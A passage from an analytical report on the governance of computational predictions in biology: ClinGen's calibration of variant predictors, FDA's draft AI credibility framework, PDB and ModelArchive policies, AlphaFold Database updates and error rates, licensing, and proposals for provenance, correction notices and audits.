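Caps can be applied without measuring the exact correlation between two kinds of evidence. They can discard useful information when the overlap is small, but this seems acceptable when a false diagnosis could lead to unnecessary treatment. Newer AI tools still depend on caps. *OtoVCE*, a 2026 description of a system that uses a language model to interpret hearing-loss variants, assumes that the items it combines are independent and cites the cap on computational evidence as a limit on any remaining correlation.

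### Criticism of the calibration

The calibration may be partly circular. Pejaver and colleagues removed variants they knew had been used to train the tools, but the diagnoses in ClinVar may themselves have relied on predictions. If a laboratory called a variant pathogenic partly because REVEL gave it a high score, testing REVEL on that variant would make it seem more accurate than it is. Stenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration assumes such influence was small. They ask laboratories to record which tool and version they used, so that later studies can check for this influence.

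AlphaMissense has a related weakness. Its developers trained it using variants from gnomAD, a database of variants found in the general population, as examples of harmless ones. ClinGen also used gnomAD as its reference for the share of pathogenic variants. Bergquist and colleagues found that AlphaMissense gave pathogenic evidence to 12.5% of the gnomAD variants, the lowest share among the tools they compared, but they could not tell whether its training was the reason.

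A single set of thresholds also doesn't account for differences between genes. Chen and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind the original calibration, estimated that the share of variants that are pathogenic ranged from almost zero to 32.2% across 648 genes, with a median of 5%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 5.8 would raise the probability that a variant is pathogenic from 1% to about 6%, but from 32.2% to 73%. The tools' scores also separate harmful variants from harmless ones better in some genes than in others.

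For *MSH2*, a gene linked to inherited cancer, ClinGen's general thresholds for REVEL gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of variants with a known classification. Thresholds that Chen and colleagues fitted to known *MSH2* variants did so for 93%, though fitting them to the same gene may have favoured them in this comparison.

Gene-specific thresholds helped AlphaMissense less clearly. They matched the required odds better in 47 of 98 genes and equally well in 17, but this result was not statistically significant. However, *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that AlphaMissense worked well for *BRCA1*, a breast cancer gene, with a pathogenic cut-off of 0.75 and a benign cut-off of 0.65. Neither value earns points under the general rules, so a laboratory following those rules would discard useful evidence about the gene.

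Most genes have too few known variants for this approach. Chen and colleagues could calibrate at least one tool separately for 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease. For another 2,637 genes, they pooled variants from parts of proteins with similar score patterns. A laboratory should prefer well-tested thresholds for a particular gene where they exist, but general thresholds remain a sensible default for other genes.

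The starting probability also depends on why someone had the test. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* compares a starting probability of 10% with one of 1%, which is closer to the figure for healthy people being screened. To count as very strong, evidence must multiply the odds by 351 at 10% and by 8,511 at 1%. A result that justifies a diagnosis in a patient with matching symptoms may therefore be too weak in someone without them.

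The professional bodies and ClinGen are now preparing a fourth version of the standards. Laner (2026) lists avoiding double counting among its goals. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, reports that laboratories tested a draft on 30 variants and reached more than 90% agreement on the broad class for 28 of them. One missense variant labelled "Predict data only" received eight points and was classified as likely pathogenic all 25 times. The poster does not specify what the label covers, so this result does not prove that one computer score would be enough for that classification. If it would be, the new rules would give predictions much more weight than the current ones do. The draft was still changing in July 2026, when ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) announced another cap.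 ClinGen states that its calculator is not for clinical use.

### FDA's credibility framework

ClinGen could calibrate its tools because thousands of variants have a known classification and every laboratory asks the same question about them. Drug companies use AI for many purposes, often without a comparable set of cases with known answers. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) therefore proposes a procedure instead of a score. The draft guidance applies to AI output that supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and is not legally binding.

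The company first states the question the model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence is relevant to the question. Third, it assesses the model's risk from two factors. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do, whether or not a model produced it. FDA gives two hypothetical examples.

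| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone decides, using patients' characteristics and laboratory values | The model checks images of every vial, and staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because a life-threatening reaction could happen at home | High, because patients could receive the wrong dose |
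| Model risk | High | Medium |

In the fourth step, the company plans how to show that the model is credible in this context. The company describes the model, its training data and how it will test the model on separate data, and reports accuracy with confidence intervals. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. This is sensible, since physicians with access to GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone in Goh's trial. FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detail for high-risk models, but sets no general accuracy threshold.

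The company then carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. If the company or FDA finds it inadequate, the company can improve the model, test it more rigorously, add safeguards or abandon that use. It can also add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model.

Suppose a company cites a predicted structure as evidence that its drug will not bind a certain human protein, and so asks to skip an animal safety study. The draft would probably apply, because the prediction supports a decision about safety. If the company had no other evidence, the model's influence would be high. A laboratory binding test would reduce that influence. A second structure predictor would reduce it much less, because it might make the same mistake. However, the draft has no equivalent of ClinGen's caps to prevent a company from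 counting both predictions.

Some models remain in use after approval, for example in a factory. FDA recommends that companies monitor these for changes in performance and repeat parts of the assessment when the model or its inputs change.

### The draft's status and the European position

FDA does not appear to have issued a final version of its January 2025 draft. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still called it a draft in February, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* listed that version in June. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that leadership changes had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Under an executive order, FDA now calls AI "Super Intelligence", so later documents may use that name.

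The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme for AI in early clinical trials. Companies and academics asked it to clarify the programme's aims and set specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and FDA jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use, checking that matches the risk, and good documentation of data. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes them as voluntary and says they extend from early research to monitoring after approval. The principles therefore cover more than FDA's draft but give less detail about what a company must show. The agencies intend them to inform later rules.

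### The exclusion of drug discovery

The draft excludes drug discovery, the stage at which companies choose a target protein and look for molecules that act on it. Drug developers use predicted structures mainly at this stage, so the framework does not apply to most of the structures they use.

FDA does not explain the exclusion in the draft, but there is a good case for it. A wrong structure at this stage mainly costs the company money, so the company has a reason to check important predictions itself. Before approval, the molecule must also pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, which measure its effects regardless of how the company found it. A chemist may use thousands of predictions in one project and discard most of the molecules within weeks. Preparing a credibility plan for each prediction would cost far more than the errors it prevented.

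Later tests can't correct every early error, however, because they don't reveal whether the model rejected a better molecule than the one being tested. In the earlier example of a screen with 100 real binders, experiments on the flagged molecules would expose the false leads but never find the 20 binders that the model had missed. A wrong choice can also harm patients, who may volunteer for a trial of a drug that never had a realistic chance of working.

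An early prediction can also influence which safety tests a company runs. If a model wrongly predicts that a drug will not bind a heart protein, the company may look less carefully for effects on the heart. The draft should apply if the company presents that prediction to FDA as evidence of safety. It is less clear whether the draft applies if the prediction only influenced the choice of tests and does not appear in the application.

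FDA has good reason to extend the framework to early predictions that lead a company to omit or narrow a safety test, even if the company does not cite them in its application. It could then ask for evidence about the few predictions that affect patients' safety without reviewing the rest. Regulating every prediction used in discovery would be excessive, because most affect only which molecule a chemist tries next.

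## How archives, journals and funders manage predicted results

Rules for diagnosis and drug approval apply when someone is about to act on a prediction. Archives, journals and funders can step in earlier, because they influence which predictions researchers store, how researchers describe them and who is told when a prediction changes. Their oldest control, which keeps purely computed structures out of the Protein Data Bank (PDB), works well, but several others depend on researchers volunteering information.

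### Experimental and computed structures

The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), the partnership that runs the PDB, once accepted structures that researchers had only calculated. According to RCSB PDB, its American member, the archive moved these to a separate section in July 2002. Since 15 October 2006 it has accepted only structures that rest substantially on measurements of real samples. A working group of structural and computational biologists recommended this policy, according to wwPDB's *2006 News* (2006).

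The partnership enforces the rule by requiring the data. Crystallographers have had to submit their X-ray measurements since 2008, and microscopists have had to submit their maps since 2016 (wwPDB, 2025). Staff check each structure and raise problems with the depositor. If serious problems remain after a year, staff withdraw the entry, or release it with a caveat if a paper describing it has already appeared.

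This policy also keeps developers who train later models on the PDB from including pure predictions by accident. But "substantially" is open to judgement. A crystal structure that began as an AlphaFold prediction qualifies, even if a few predicted details remain in it. The PDB also accepts integrative structures, which combine several kinds of evidence and need only be partly based on experiment. Depositors must supply the starting models for these structures and explain how they combined them with the data, so readers can trace what came from a prediction.

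Computed structures have had their own archive, the Basel-based ModelArchive, since 2013. Depositors must provide the identity of each molecule, the software, steps and input data, and an estimate of the model's accuracy (Tauriello, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2025, *ModelArchive*). Staff check that the modelled sequence matches its stated source and return incomplete submissions. They don't reject models for low confidence, so a ModelArchive code indicates that the record is complete, not that the structure is accurate.

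The main weakness is that deposition is voluntary. By the end of 2024 the archive held 618,491 models from only 279 depositors. PDBj's *ModelCIF extension* (2022) reports that structural biologists are "strongly encouraged" to use it, but many papers handle predictions in other ways. *Structural basis for N-glycopeptide preference in an infant-derived Bifidobacterium bifidum PNGaseA* has its measured structures in the PDB and its predicted ones in the supplement. *Intraflagellar transport protein IFT172 contains a C-terminal ubiquitin-binding U-box-like domain* names the exact AlphaFold version used, but its data statement gives an archive code only for the crystal structure, not the predicted models. A reader can work with either arrangement, but a program searching for every model made with a faulty version would probably miss the models in both papers.

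ModelCIF, the standard file format for computed models, can now record provenance in much more detail. In *ModelCIF Update*, Tauriello, Lill and colleagues (2026) added fields for experimental evidence that a complex does or does not exist. They also ask protein designers how many candidates they generated and which filters they applied, because the best of 10,000 designs will score well even if the method rarely works. The team consulted depositors and kept the additions short to avoid burdening them. Depositors still describe much of the procedure in free text, which software cannot easily check.

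### Labels on the website and in the file

RCSB PDB shows about a million computed models on the same website as the PDB's entries. Its *Computed Structure Models and RCSB.org* explains that a dark-blue flask marks an experimental structure and a cyan computer marks a computed one. Computed models also have identifiers beginning with AF (AlphaFold Database) or MA (ModelArchive). Searches leave out computed models unless the user turns on a switch to include them.

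Excluding computed models by default is sensible, because when they are included they outnumber experimental structures by about four to one. *RCSB protein data Bank* (Rose, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 250,000 experimental structures and more than one million computed models.

Labels on a web page are less useful to someone who has downloaded the coordinates and opened them in another program. AlphaFold's files store pLDDT, its confidence score, in the column where a crystal structure records how blurred each atom is. A high pLDDT means the prediction is more certain, but a high value in a crystal structure means the atom's position is less certain. Software that colours both by the same scale will make the parts of an AlphaFold model predicted with the most confidence look like the least certain parts of a crystal structure.

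### The 2026 release of predicted complexes

The AlphaFold Database consists of predictions, so its managers control quality by choosing which ones to display. On 16 March 2026 they announced a large set of homodimers, complexes made of two copies of the same protein. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, predicted 23.4 million of them and gave 1,754,242, or 7.5%, their own pages. A complex had to meet three criteria:

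- An ipSAE of at least 0.6. This interface score can differ depending on which chain it starts from, so the team used the lower of the two values.
- A mean pLDDT of at least 70.
- No more than ten places where backbone atoms overlap.

The team tested the first criterion on proteins whose structures entered the PDB after September 2021. The set contained 1,968 homodimers and 2,211 proteins that the PDB lists as single chains. The preprint gives a precision of 0.859 and a recall of 0.655, which correspond to roughly these counts:

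| Structure in the PDB | Accepted by the cut-off | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Homodimer | 1,289 | 679 |
| Single chain | 212 | 1,999 |

About 14% of the proteins accepted as homodimers were single chains, and the cut-off missed a third of the real homodimers. The share of false acceptances in the database could be higher than 14%, because homodimers made up nearly half of the test proteins but may be a much smaller share of all proteins.

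The test results do not carry over directly to the full set of 23.4 million predictions. In the test, the cut-off wrongly accepted 9.6% of the single chains. At that rate, at least 9.6% of all the predictions would have passed, even if none of the proteins formed a dimer. Only 7.5% met all three criteria. The other two criteria account for part of the difference, but the test proteins were probably also unusual, since laboratories had managed to measure all of them.

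The true error rate depends heavily on how often the criteria accept proteins that don't form homodimers, which nobody has measured. If the criteria accept 40% of real homodimers and 1% of other proteins, a pass rate of 7.5% implies that about 11% of the displayed complexes are false. If they accept 3% of other proteins, the figure is 35%. The test also checked only whether a protein forms a homodimer, so a real homodimer would have counted as a success even if AlphaFold had joined its chains in the wrong place.

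The website sorts the displayed complexes into further groups and labels the 342,738 with an ipSAE below 0.7 "low-confidence". These make up a fifth of the set, which Han and colleagues call high-confidence overall. The label on the entry page is more useful to users than that overall description.

Predictions that failed the criteria are available only as a list and by bulk download. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* puts their number at 18 million, although the preprint's totals imply nearly 22 million. Han and colleagues wanted to reduce over-interpretation in everyday use while keeping the data available to method developers. This is a fair compromise, because some of the rejected predictions are of real complexes. But people who download in bulk also build other databases and train new models. The scores come with the files, but nobody checks whether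 these users take them into account.

The team was more cautious with heterodimers, which join two different proteins. About 57,000 of 7.6 million predictions met the same criteria, but the chains in these pairs tended to be similar in length and sequence, which suggests that the criteria favour complexes resembling homodimers. The team therefore called the results tentative and postponed their release until it had calibrated the scores further.

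Delay can also do harm, because a prediction of a single chain can be misleading when the chain's partner is missing. AlphaFold's model of one slime mould protein is fragmented, with a mean pLDDT of 51. When the researchers predicted two copies together, each chain completed the other's fold and the mean rose to 86. A related measured structure has the same arrangement. Sameer Velankar, whose team manages the database, told The Scientist that the complexes are still predictions and that users can report errors.

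### Outdated sequences

An unchanged prediction can become wrong for a protein when biologists revise the protein's sequence. Tsitsa and colleagues compared the AlphaFold Database with the June 2025 release of UniProt and found conflicts in 631 of 20,504 full-length human entries, or 3.1%. UniProt had dropped 116 of these proteins as redundant and changed the length of another 295 sequences. The rest had the same length but different residues. UniProt links 136 of the 631 to a disease.

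One conflicting entry is for ZNT2, a zinc transporter. Its current sequence has about 50 more residues than the one AlphaFold used, and the insertion changes where the model places the parts that cross the cell membrane. The rate of conflict was 2.5% for mouse and 0.08% for baker's yeast, whose sequences biologists revise less often. The rate was 47% for zebrafish, almost entirely because UniProt had removed thousands of obsolete or duplicate entries.

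Even a small revision to a protein's sequence can cause errors by shifting the numbering of its residues. *3DSeqCheck* (Conev, Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the human protein PRAMEF26. One database still offered an old model of it that lacks 96 residues near the start. Geneticists describe one variant as a change to the leucine at position 107, but in the old model that leucine is at position 11 and position 107 holds a methionine. A program that tests the variant on this model could alter the wrong residue, and common molecular viewers would give no warning.

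The AlphaFold Database's managers resolved the conflicts with an update in October 2025. Bertoni and colleagues, who run the database, acknowledge that it had fallen several years behind UniProt. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* give the changes from version 4 to version 6:

| What happened to the entry | Number |
|---|---:|
| Added | 65,711,653 |
| Removed because UniProt had archived the sequence | 39,324,993 |
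| Predicted again because the sequence had changed | 276,539 |
| Kept with its old coordinates | 175,082,297 |

The last group makes up 73% of the current total. These entries received the label "v6" and updated descriptions, but their atomic coordinates are unchanged from version 4. The label therefore shows which UniProt release an entry matches, not when the structure was predicted. Goddard had earlier pointed out, in *AlphaFold database "version" number differs from "release" number causing confusion*, that the database's second and third releases both used files marked version 2, so a paper that cites "release 3" can lead readers to the wrong file.

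Users can check whether an entry has changed by looking it up in a large machine-readable file on EMBL-EBI's download server. The website shows only the newest model, but older ones are available on the server as whole proteomes. The release notes don't mention notifying people who had downloaded a model that later changed. They do include a warning that links in the old format no longer lead directly to a model's page, which will affect some published papers.

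### A correction that reached other databases

In October 2022 Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI announced that a numerical bug had affected about 4% of the predictions in the AlphaFold database, roughly eight million structures. Igor Tolstoy, at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, had noticed that nearly identical sequences had very different confidence (pLDDT) scores. The two organizations published a list of the affected entries, replaced the structures and kept the old files for comparison.

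RCSB PDB then updated its own copies, which improved 26,934 of its 999,255 AlphaFold models. It bases its identifiers for these models on the original ones, so each copy is easier to match with its source. The damage was probably limited because the faulty predictions also had low confidence scores. A bug that left the scores high would have been much harder to notice.

Corrections do not always reach the resources that depend on the corrected data. When Conev and colleagues wrote in December 2025, AlphaMissense still relied on the old structures or sequences, as did AlphaFill, a database that adds missing ligands to AlphaFold's models. Their program 3DSeqCheck compares any structure with the current UniProt entry, but a user has to suspect a problem before running it. UniProt and the modelling service SWISS-MODEL did better during the backlog by displaying warnings beside outdated models.

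The AlphaFold Database will go out of date again unless its partners keep updating it. They say they plan to, but the database's home page gives no schedule, and UniProt (2026) had reached its fourth release of the year by November. UniProt (2025) also planned to cut its number of proteins by 43% to concentrate on the best genome for each species. The dropped sequences remain in a separate archive. Since the AlphaFold Database retires whatever UniProt drops, its next full update could remove many sound predictions.

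St. Jude Children's Research Hospital offers a partial substitute called AlphaSync, which predicts a structure again when UniProt changes the protein's sequence. Its developers found a backlog of 60,000 outdated structures when they began, according to AZoLifeSciences' *AlphaSync Brings Continuous Updates to Global Protein Structure Predictions* (2025). AlphaSync's *Download updated protein structures* lists 70,883 structures matched to a 2026 release of UniProt, along with the AlphaFold version and settings used to predict them.

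Small services like this can disappear. Rigden and Fernández (2025) report in *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue* that they removed 319 dead addresses from a list of molecular biology databases, which now has 2,173 entries. Some of the removed databases may have closed years earlier, but the number is still a reason to keep copies of any service that others depend on.

### Ownership of the models and the data

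Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI renewed their agreement on the AlphaFold database in October 2025. In its announcement, EMBL promised continued open access but did not state how long the agreement lasts, who pays how much or what happens if one side leaves. Google DeepMind holds the copyright in its predictions and licenses them for any use, including commercial use, as long as users give credit. It cannot withdraw this licence from people who already have copies. AlphaFold 2's code and trained network are free to use on similar terms.

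When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, Google DeepMind offered a website with a daily limit on predictions but did not release the code. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter objecting that nobody could properly test or build on the model. *Nature* normally expects authors to share code, but its editors defended the exception, partly by arguing that journals should encourage companies to submit their research to peer review.

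The company released the code that November, after a six-month delay, and gives the trained network to academics on request for non-commercial use only. Its terms also forbid training a similar predictor on AlphaFold 3's output. These restrictions affect record-keeping as well as research. ModelArchive accepts AlphaFold 3 models and displays the terms beside them, but it has to leave them out of services that require a more permissive licence. Even the best-documented predictions from a restricted model can therefore be harder to find than those from an open one.

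Other groups soon produced open alternatives. Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix are free for commercial use, so drug companies and independent testers can run them without permission. Researchers can also switch to them if another developer changes its terms. Other models are private, such as those of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company and sister of Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot run these models to test them, so a published result from one deserves trust only as far as the accompanying experiments support it.

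All of these models depend on public data. The PDB places no restrictions on its structures, so a company that trains on them has no obligation to the archive. In the United States, the archive relies on grants from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy. UniProt relies on the NIH, EMBL and the Swiss government. These grants need regular renewal, and the recent gap in CASP's funding shows that a valued scientific service can lose support.

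The effects of a withdrawal would depend on who left.

| Party that withdraws | What would remain | What would stop or suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AlphaFold 2 and its existing predictions | Money and expertise for updates |
| EMBL-EBI | Copies on Google's cloud service and elsewhere | The website, user support and links to other databases |
| NVIDIA, which helped to compute the complexes | The complexes already released | Part of the computing for new ones |
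| UniProt's funders | Existing sequences and identifiers | Corrections and new entries |
| The PDB's funders | Existing structures | Checks on new structures, and a shared source of training and test data |

If Google DeepMind left, others could legally continue with AlphaFold 2, which would limit the damage. But Labcompare reports that recreating the complexes alone would take about 17 million hours on graphics processors, which would cost $34 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

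Losing the PDB would do more lasting harm than losing the AlphaFold database. Existing models would keep working, but researchers would have no shared source of new measurements to reveal errors. Public funders should therefore protect the measurements first, even though the predictions attract more attention. The AlphaFold database is more likely to fall out of date than to lose a partner suddenly. It fell years behind UniProt while both partners were still committed to it.

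### Journal and funder rules

Journals have long required authors to deposit experimental structures in the PDB, and editors can enforce this by asking for the entry's code. Checking a structure's quality is harder because referees cannot obtain unreleased structures from wwPDB. It encourages editors to ask authors for the structure's validation report, but some publishers, including *Nature*'s, require it.

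No comparable requirement has become standard for predicted structures. Tauriello and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they still had to work out deposition guidelines with publishers and funders. A journal's general rules on methods and data cover predictions, so an editor can ask for the model version, input sequence and confidence scores, but whether this happens depends on the editor and the referees.

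Rules on disclosing AI were a response to chatbots and mostly concern who is responsible for a manuscript's text, rather than how predicted results are reported. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told authors to disclose AI tools used in producing a manuscript and has ruled out AI systems as authors. Many other journals have similar policies. A researcher can comply by reporting that a chatbot improved the grammar and still omit the settings used to predict a structure on which the whole argument depends.

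Funders also lack specific standards for predicted results. The NIH has required most applicants to submit a plan for sharing data since January 2023, but the policy sets no specific standard for predicted structures. In 2023 the NIH also barred reviewers from using generative AI to assess applications, and in 2025 it announced that it would not accept applications that AI had substantially written. The two AI rules protect confidentiality and originality, but they do not show whether a funded project relied on a bad prediction.

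Journals can correct or retract a paper, but the process is slow and often depends on the people who made the error. The correction to the A-Lab paper appeared in 2026, more than two years after the original. The critics who found that DeepECTransformer had misidentified YciO had to publish their findings in another journal.

Archive rules can also make errors harder to correct. If someone outside the original team finds an error in a PDB entry and builds a better model from the same data, wwPDB will release the new model only after a peer-reviewed paper describes it. This rule keeps out careless revisions, but it requires a publication for even a small, obvious correction. When a team retracts its own entry, the team's leader is responsible for telling the associated paper's corresponding author, but readers who relied on the entry or the paper may never find out.

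### Mandatory provenance

Requiring a provenance record for every published prediction would take little work and would make most other controls easier. The record would need at least the exact sequence, the model and its version, the settings, the confidence scores and any licence restrictions. Software could fill in nearly all of this when it makes the prediction, and ModelCIF already provides a format. Journals could enforce the rule as they do for structures in the PDB, by refusing to publish a paper until it has an archive code.

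The requirement would help others find wrong predictions later, as Andorf and colleagues did when they traced the rat kinase labels to faulty mouse entries, but it would not catch them by itself. The main risk is that journals ask for too much. A long form would encourage careless answers, and requiring open licences would exclude papers that used AlphaFold 3. ModelArchive avoids the licensing problem by accepting restricted models and displaying their terms. Its decision not to reject low-confidence models is also worth copying, because a minimum score would hide uncertain predictions without making anyone's work more accurate.

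### Correction notices

Databases could send each correction to the services that copied the original entry. Every copy would record the source's identifier and version. When the source changed, a program would compare the recorded versions with the current one and notify the managers of each outdated copy. Authors and readers could subscribe to updates on the entries they had used.

The October 2025 update suggests that the volume of notices would be manageable. Only about one in 630 of the entries that stayed in the database had a new sequence. The 39 million removals are a bigger problem, because most of them probably reflect housekeeping at UniProt, and users who receive too many trivial notices will ignore the important ones. A notice should state whether the sequence was wrong, the prediction was faulty or the entry had merely moved. The service that receives the notice also needs someone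 to act on it, and a database whose grant has ended has no one to do so.

### Independent audits

An audit would test a random sample of predictions and publish the error rate. The 2026 complexes are a good candidate because their real error rate is unknown and could plausibly be 11% or 35%. Auditors would need roughly 500 complexes to measure an error rate of about 14% to within three percentage points. Mohnen and Gans report that determining a structure by experiment costs $100,000 to $300,000, so an audit that did this for every complex would cost $50 million to $150 million.

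A cheaper audit could check only whether a protein pairs with itself, not how. Some instruments can show this by weighing proteins in solution. Assuming each test costs $2,000, auditors could check 200 complexes for $400,000 and estimate the share of false ones to within about five percentage points. They would have to report the proteins they failed to produce, since these may differ from the rest. Rembeza and Engqvist could test only 65 of their 122 enzymes because they failed to produce the others.

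Auditing after release avoids delaying useful data, as long as the database's managers agree in advance to change the labels if the audit results are bad. EMBL-EBI has the expertise to audit the database but also manages it, so independent assessors like CASP's would be a better choice.

### Paid replication and support for several models

Unlike an audit, paid replication would target the predictions that would do the most damage if wrong, such as a structure used in many drug projects or a function copied into thousands of database entries. Funders would pay laboratories to run these tests, because most of the benefit goes to others and no single user has enough reason to pay. The results would not give a general error rate, and a committee choosing the targets could favour fashionable proteins. Reserving part of the money for neglected protein families would reduce that bias and add the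 measurements most useful for future models. Funders would also have to guarantee publication, because journals may have little interest in a result that only confirms or refutes an earlier claim.

Supporting several models lets researchers switch if one owner raises prices, changes its licence or loses interest. It is less effective as a check on errors, because predictors with different owners can still fail on the same unfamiliar protein if they were all trained on the PDB. A funder that wants fewer shared errors should spend its next grant on new kinds of measurement or on methods that use different evidence, and pay for another AlphaFold-like model only if the existing open ones are at risk.
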